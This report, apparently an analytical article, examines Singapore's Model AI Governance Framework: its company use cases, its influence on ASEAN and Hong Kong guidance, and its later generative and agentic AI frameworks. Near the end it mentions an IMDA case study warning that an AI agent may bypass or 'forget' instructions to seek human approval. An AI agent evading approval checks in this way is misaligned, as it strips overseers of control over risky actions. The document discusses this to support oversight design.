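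The approach reportedly "saved considerable time", but DBS doesn't say how many hours it saved, how much it reduced false alarms or, most importantly, how many suspicious transactions the model wrongly dismissed. Since staff don't review the alerts the model dismisses with high confidence, the bank could keep missing the same kind of launderer without finding out. Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts would help, but DBS doesn't mention doing this. The framework does accept some secrecy about money-laundering checks, and MAS may well know more than the public does.

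### HSBC and Ngee Ann Polytechnic

HSBC kept people more closely involved in its decisions on personal loans. A neural network gave each application a score and placed the applicant in a risk tier. Staff then considered the score alongside the applicant's debts, income and credit history before deciding whether to lend. An independent team inside the bank validated models before deployment, and a customer who appealed could trigger a review of the reasons behind the score.

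The bank reported no figures for speed, defaults or differences between groups of applicants. It also said it "would be" putting in place notices to tell customers when it uses AI. So one of the framework's showcase adopters had apparently not yet fully followed the advice on disclosure that was already in the first edition.

Ngee Ann Polytechnic, a Singapore college, reported that its staff used to spend 470 hours reviewing over 4,000 early-admission applications to three of its schools. In July 2019 it piloted a system that reads the applicants' written statements in two hours and selects people for interview. Lecturers then read the statements of everyone the system did not select, and can invite them too. Even with this manual work, the polytechnic reported saving 135 hours.

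Human oversight accounts for roughly the difference between 468 hours and 135, and the polytechnic had reason to accept the extra work. The model's accuracy was 76%, so it would have turned away some deserving applicants if nobody had checked. DBS and the polytechnic both call their approach human-over-the-loop, but the label alone is a poor guide to how much protection people have. The polytechnic's staff check every application that the model rejects, while DBS's staff skip the alerts that the bank's model dismisses with high confidence.

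The polytechnic also reported that 92% of applicants were satisfied with the system. It collected these ratings at the end of an online chat with the system's chatbot, so they probably reflect the chat more than the fairness of the selection. The case also has a minor problem with explainability. The supplier had explained the model to the polytechnic, but a footnote wrongly describes BERT, the language model behind it, as a combination of recurrent and convolutional networks. BERT uses a different design called a transformer.

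### Grab, pymetrics and UCARE.AI

The PDPC also included shorter company examples in the second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. Grab, a ride-hailing company, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute without human review. Even if each review took only ten seconds, Grab would need more than 800 reviewers working at any moment. Grab also reasoned that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. That is surely right for a passenger who waits a few extra minutes, but allocations also affect drivers' incomes. A driver who regularly gets worse trips could lose a lot of money over a year, even if no single allocation looks serious.

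pymetrics sells hiring assessments. It tests a client's best employees, builds a profile of their traits and compares applicants with it. Before deployment, each model must pass the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, under which the selection rate for any protected group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. If 50 of 100 men pass, at least 40 of 100 women must pass too. The company tests again on real applicants after deployment and adjusts the model if it finds bias.

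The rule gives a company a number to meet, which the framework's own text on fairness does not. It can also catch discrimination through proxies, because it depends on who passes and not on which variables the model uses. But it doesn't test whether the right people pass, so a model that chose 50 men on merit and 40 women at random would satisfy it.

UCARE.AI estimates hospital bills for patients at four Singapore hospitals owned by Parkway Pantai. In an annex to the first edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, the company claimed a fourfold improvement in accuracy over the hospitals' previous system. In the Compendium, it reported 82% accuracy and no customer complaints since deployment in November 2018. It doesn't define accuracy in either document. If the two figures use the same measure, the old system was about 20% accurate, but the first claim may instead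 mean that errors fell to a quarter of their former size.

For six procedures, including tonsil and gallbladder removal, Parkway guaranteed the estimate as the final price, even if the patient needed additional treatment. This probably protects patients from a bad estimate better than having staff check each one, because the hospital covers the extra cost if the estimate is too low.

### The second volume

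The second volume of the PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* came out on 15 October 2020. It covers Google, Microsoft, the City of Darwin in Australia, and TAIGER, a Singapore company that automates document processing. It also describes four projects by AI Singapore, a national programme that builds AI systems with companies and uses a checklist based partly on ISAGO.

The city of Darwin piloted ISAGO while installing 138 security cameras with software that counts pedestrians and vehicles. It said that using the guide had "ensured" it met stringent standards, but did not publish its answers or name any gap it had found. The case study also cites a 38% drop in commercial break-ins in the year to July 2020. The drop is at best evidence about the cameras, not the guide, and the year included the first months of the pandemic.

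One of AI Singapore's projects had a better test. RenalTeam, which runs dialysis centres, wanted to predict which patients would need hospital treatment. Nurses recorded their own predictions for a month. AI Singapore then ran the model on the same patients and compared both sets of predictions with what happened. The model's precision was 36% better than the nurses', so a smaller share of its warnings were false. PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* doesn't report how many hospitalisations the nurses and the model each missed, which matters at least as much to patients. RenalTeam left the final decision with the nurses.

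In two other cases, companies relaxed human oversight as they gained experience. IBM's engineers at first reviewed every prediction about defective products, but later reviewed only the batches that the model flagged as high-risk. TAIGER's clients start by verifying the information that its software extracts, then move to scheduled checks. The framework treats oversight as a choice to revisit, and these cases give some idea of how companies do so, though neither company said what error rate justified the change.

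### What the cases are evidence for

The two volumes are good evidence that large and small organisations can carry out many of the framework's practices. They also show how companies interpret its vaguer terms, sometimes in ways the PDPC might not have intended. To reduce bias, for instance, MSD excluded gender and ethnicity from a model that predicts which employees will leave. This goes against the framework's warning about removing attributes too early, unless MSD kept them for testing, though its use case includes no mention of this.

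The cases can't show whether the framework reduced harm, because the organisations chose to take part, mostly described successes, and didn't compare their results with those of similar organisations that didn't use the framework. The organisations admitted a few problems. Google found that its celebrity-recognition tool's error rates differed by skin tone, and traced part of the gap to mislabelled test data. Microsoft recalled having to take its Tay chatbot offline after users taught it to behave badly. But no organisation described a case in which following the framework had failed to prevent harm.

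It is also hard to tell what effect the framework had, because an organisation could appear in the Compendium for practices that were merely "aligned" with the framework. HSBC had based its system for managing model risk on US guidance from 2011, and Google had published its AI principles in 2018, before the framework's first edition.

The cases also cannot show how common adoption is, and the official figures help little. The headline of IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020) says that fifteen global companies had taken up the framework, while a footnote refers to "takeup and alignment from over fifteen organisations". An IMDA annex lists eight organisations featured in the second edition, and the Compendium's first volume also features eight. MSD is in both, so together they name exactly fifteen organisations. The adoption figure may therefore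 be little more than a count of the published examples.

Later statements are no more precise. In April 2023 the government named DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as adopters, all of which had already appeared in the Compendium. It did so in a parliamentary answer reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023). IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) mentions only "a diverse range of organisations". MDDI (2026) told Parliament that the government publishes annual data on how many businesses use AI, but a business can use AI without having read the framework.

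A survey by the consultancy PwC comes a little closer. TechNode Global reported that 47% of the Singapore respondents had a documented responsible AI framework. But according to The Edge Singapore, only 30 of the 1,217 executives surveyed in 2025 were from Singapore, so the 47% is about 14 people. Even if the 30 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 65%. The frameworks may also have had nothing to do with the PDPC's.

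## Reception abroad and Singapore's later frameworks, 2019 to 2026

In April 2019, Singapore's AI governance initiatives won a prize in the ethics category at the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations forum. The prize covered the Model Framework, the Advisory Council and the research programme. The public consultation on the framework was still open, so the judges could have seen little evidence of results.

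Lawyers also welcomed the project. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) called the list of adopters "impressive" because it included large technology companies and global financial institutions. The list is evidence that big companies liked the framework, but not that it changed what they did. Other governments' documents are a better guide to its influence, because anyone can compare their wording with Singapore's.

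### What ASEAN copied

On 2 February 2024, digital ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) met in Singapore and endorsed a voluntary regional guide to AI governance and ethics, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Much of the guide comes from the Model Framework. The guide's four main parts have the same titles as the framework's (ASEAN, 2024), including "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making". That title dates from the second edition, so ASEAN must have worked from the 2020 text.

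ASEAN also kept the PDPC's harm matrix, three levels of oversight and example of the stock-picking algorithm. It moved the three extra factors in the PDPC's footnote, such as the reversibility of harm, into its main text almost word for word, and kept the examples of high-speed trading and driverless vehicles.

ASEAN acknowledged only part of this borrowing. It cited the Model Framework as an example of existing guidance and recommended ISAGO as a reference on reducing risk. But it named only UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's ethics guidelines as examples of the texts it consulted in drafting. It also included questions for project teams, such as "Will AI actually improve the problem, or cause new ones?" These resemble ISAGO's questions only in method, since ASEAN arranged them by stage of development, while ISAGO follows the framework's four areas.

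Some of ASEAN's changes are improvements. It replaced the PDPC's confusing satellite navigation example of human-over-the-loop with a driver who keeps both hands on the wheel while the car drives itself. It warned that a person who approves a reliable system's outputs all day may start clicking "approve" out of habit, which is close to the Non-Profit Working Group's 2019 objection. It also told companies to ask how many people a system could affect. Singapore's matrix omits this, though it matters a great deal to a company with a large fleet of driverless cars.

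ASEAN also tried to attach risk levels to the matrix, with less success. It defines a system with low severity and low probability of harm as minimal risk, and one with high severity "and/or" high probability as high risk. These definitions cover all four cells of the two-by-two grid, leaving none for the medium level that ASEAN also describes. They also conflict with the PDPC's example of an online food shop. A shop that often makes poor suggestions has a high probability of minor harm, so under ASEAN's definition it is high risk and needs tight human control. Yet ASEAN's own example of a system that can run without human control is a recommendation algorithm.

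The new levels treat a system as high risk when the harm it could cause is severe but unlikely, a case for which the PDPC never gave an answer. The developer of the driverless car now knows that it needs tight human control, but the next paragraph of the guide repeats that keeping a human in the loop would be impractical.

Singapore also supplied three of the six organisations in ASEAN's use cases: UCARE.AI, the Ministry of Education and the government's Smart Nation Group. The Smart Nation Group has a control that ISAGO's suggested arrangement lacks. Government teams building products on large language models can experiment freely, but a central group must approve each product before outside users test it and again before full release.

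### Hong Kong and the trade agreements

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), published a model framework for organisations that buy AI systems and use them with personal data. PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has four parts: governance; risk and human oversight; building and running systems; and communication with stakeholders. They cover much the same topics as Singapore's, in the same order but under different titles. Chambers' *Key points of AI data protection and privacy regulations in Hong Kong* shows that the PCPD was already using this structure in its 2021 guidance. A regulator could easily arrive at it independently, since a company has to put someone in charge before it can assess risks, and build a system before explaining it to customers.

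The two documents are closer in their details. The PDPC advised companies to know how data were "collected, curated and moved within the organisation" and how they stay accurate over time. The PCPD asked for records of how data were "collected, curated and transferred within the organisation" and how their quality is maintained over time. The PCPD listed the second edition among its 33 references and probably borrowed some wording from it, but the two documents differ overall.

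The PCPD was more willing to say which systems need close oversight. It named several uses that may carry higher risk, including assessing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for welfare. High-risk systems should have a human in the loop, while minimal- or low-risk systems can run without one. The middle level is "human-in-command", in which people oversee the system and intervene when necessary, much like Singapore's human-over-the-loop. But companies may also choose this level when keeping a human in the loop is not cost-effective, so a high-risk system could get weaker oversight.

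The PCPD also said companies should list the uses of AI they consider unacceptable and disallow them. For any other system, they should accept the remaining risk only after reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable, and only if the benefits to stakeholders significantly outweigh it. A driverless car company that applied this test would have to ask whether the best available oversight was good enough, which Singapore's matrix does not require.

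Singapore's trade agreements are less closely connected to the Model Framework. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of June 2020, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand agreed to try to promote AI governance frameworks, taking into account principles such as explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. These principles match the Model Framework's two guiding principles, but they match the OECD's 2019 AI principles at least as well, and "human-centred values" is the OECD's phrase. Singapore's 2020 digital economy agreement with Australia has a similar clause. The clauses help Singapore promote its approach abroad, but they don't require any company to follow it.

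### Is voluntary guidance enough?

Most published comment on this question concerns the ASEAN guide, but the arguments apply equally to Singapore's framework. The US-ASEAN Business Council praised ASEAN's "light-touch, risk-based approach" as more pragmatic than the EU's AI Act, and pointed out that member states differ widely in digital readiness and institutional capacity. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs argued in the National Law Review that guidance suits a diverse region where many markets are at an early stage. Both represent or advise companies, which have an interest in avoiding regulation. Still, a business that operates in ten countries benefits from using one set of procedures, and some governments in the region would struggle to enforce a complicated AI law.

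Another advantage is that agencies can revise guidance faster than most legislatures could amend a law. The PDPC revised its framework within a year, and IMDA took only four months to revise its guidance on AI agents in 2026.

The argument against voluntary guidance is that it fails to protect some people. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts ASEAN's voluntary guide with the EU's act, which has enforceable compliance obligations. Suppose a company in Singapore uses AI to reject a job applicant. The Model Framework encourages the company to tell her about the AI and to offer a review. If the company does neither, she can't complain to anyone that it ignored the framework, and she may not think to complain if she doesn't know about the AI.

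Supporters can point out that other laws still apply. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* makes this point about the 2026 guidance, which is voluntary but leaves organisations legally accountable for what their agents do. However, other laws only help when one of them covers the harm. A lender could comply with the PDPA by collecting accurate data lawfully and keeping them secure, and still use them to make an unfair decision. The Model Framework also doesn't help determine who should pay, since it doesn't cover legal liability.

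The argument that AI changes too quickly to legislate is strong for technical advice, which soon goes out of date, but much weaker for remedies. A right to learn that AI was involved in a decision, or to have a person review it, would be as useful with 2026 models as with 2019 ones. Singapore could have legislated a few such rights and left the rest of the framework voluntary.

Kristina Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, instead recommended using the ASEAN guide as a basis for more regional engagement on AI (Fong, 2024). That might eventually lead to common standards, but it would not help the job applicant in the meantime.

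### AI Verify and the data protection guidelines

Singapore's next step was to make companies' claims easier to check. In May 2022, IMDA and the PDPC launched AI Verify, a testing framework with software that a company runs on its own model. The software tests the model for fairness, explainability and robustness. For principles that software can't measure, such as accountability, the company answers questions about its processes and cites documents as evidence. The company then receives a report it can show to customers or business partners.

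Like ISAGO, AI Verify was a voluntary self-assessment, but it replaced some written answers with measurements. Instead of writing that it had checked its lending model for bias, a bank could now report the model's error rates for different groups. IMDA did not set acceptable rates or guarantee that a tested system would be free of bias. The bank also chose the test data, so how convincing a good report was depended on that choice. At launch, the software could test conventional predictive models but not the chatbots that became popular a few months later.

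In March 2024, the PDPC issued advisory guidelines on how the PDPA applies to personal data used in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. They explain, for example, when a company can train a model on customers' data without asking for new consent, and what to tell customers when it does need consent. Guidelines on generative AI followed in July 2026. The guidelines show how the PDPC interprets a law it can enforce with fines, though they are not legally binding. They overlap with the Model Framework on data and disclosure, but the framework's advice on human oversight and internal governance remains voluntary.

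### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, raised problems that the 2020 text barely covers. A chatbot can invent facts, reproduce copyrighted work or help someone impersonate a politician without making a decision about a customer. The Working Group had pointed out this gap in 2019.

Singapore published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* as separate guidance on 30 May 2024. It describes the 2019 and 2020 editions as groundwork for "traditional AI". It keeps their aim of building trust without holding back innovation, but covers nine areas instead of four. The new areas include incident reporting, security, and content provenance (ways to show where content came from). Several are the responsibility of model developers and governments, because a shop that rents a chatbot can't retrain it or set up a national system for reporting incidents.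 Unlike the earlier editions, the framework also addresses legal liability, and suggests sharing responsibility according to how much control each party has.

ASEAN followed Singapore again in January 2025, when it published a supplement on generative AI (ASEAN, 2025). The supplement's last three areas are content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for public good, which are also the last three areas of Singapore's framework, in the same order.

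### Human oversight in 2020 and 2026

AI agents prompted the next revision. An agent is software that plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a user's goal. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that agents can update a database or make a payment, and that people may trust them too much after they have worked reliably for a while.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) came out on 22 January. An expanded version followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Both versions build explicitly on the 2020 text. They keep its method of weighing the likelihood of harm against its severity, and its insistence that people remain accountable. They replace most of its advice on how a person should supervise the system:

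| | Second edition, 2020 | Agentic framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a level of oversight | a decision-making process | individual actions within a task |
| Levels | three | four |
| Reversibility | a factor in a footnote | a main risk factor and a reason to require approval |
| Keeping reviewers effective | training to interpret outputs | training, plus tracking of override rates and response times |
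| When no person can step in | safe shutdown, for safety-critical systems | refusal of the action by default |

The change from processes to actions matters most. If an agent completes 50 tasks a day and each takes 40 actions, human-in-the-loop in the 2020 sense would require 2,000 approvals a day, and the reviewer would soon stop reading the requests. IMDA accepted that watching every agent continuously is impractical at scale. It recommended approval at checkpoints, such as before an agent permanently deletes data, makes a payment or does something unusual, like choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

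The four levels describe how work is divided between the person and the agent. At the first level, a person approves every action. At the second, the two work together and the agent asks for approval before significant steps. At the third, the agent asks only at critical steps or after failures. At the fourth, it asks for no approval, though someone may audit its work later. In 2020, human-over-the-loop covered most of this range, which is one reason DBS and Ngee Ann Polytechnic could use the same label for very different arrangements.

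In January, IMDA advised companies to audit human oversight regularly but did not say how. In May, it suggested tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without thinking, or that the agent is good. If 1% of an agent's requests are faulty, a reviewer who sees 200 requests has about a 13% chance of seeing no faulty ones, and would then be right to approve them all. A better test would be to slip in deliberately faulty requests and count how many the reviewer catches.

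In the May version, IMDA also gave firmer advice on where to put controls, preferring limits built into the system to instructions written for the agent, especially for risky actions. Its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask for approval. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, even if it forgets the instruction.

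Parts of the 2020 approach survive in practice at Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work. Dayos scored each type of request to its IT department on the severity of a mistake, whether the action was reversible and whether human oversight was feasible. Severity is one axis of the old harm matrix, and reversibility and the feasibility of oversight are two of the three factors in the PDPC's footnote. Dayos left out probability, the matrix's other axis.

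An agent handled about 60% of requests, such as those for password resets and access, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnosed the problem and an engineer had to approve the fix. The agent was not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos's levels of oversight therefore include keeping the AI out of a task, which the second edition's levels did not.

The first group of actions is less safe than Dayos suggests. Dayos called these actions fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. If the agent wrongly gives an employee access to salary records, the company can withdraw the access later, but the employee may already have read the records. The employee who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, and is unlikely to object to getting too much access. IMDA's table of risk factors includes whether an agent can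 reach sensitive data. Considering that factor would have revealed this problem, but Dayos's three questions do not cover it.

The second edition is still Singapore's general, voluntary guide to AI governance, used alongside the newer guidance. IMDA's latest update to the agentic framework, on 5 June 2026, still linked to the 2020 text as the source of the responsible AI practices it built on. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) described the relationship in the same way at the end of July. A company using AI to score loans would start with the second edition and turn to the later frameworks if it added a chatbot or let an agent pay out the money.
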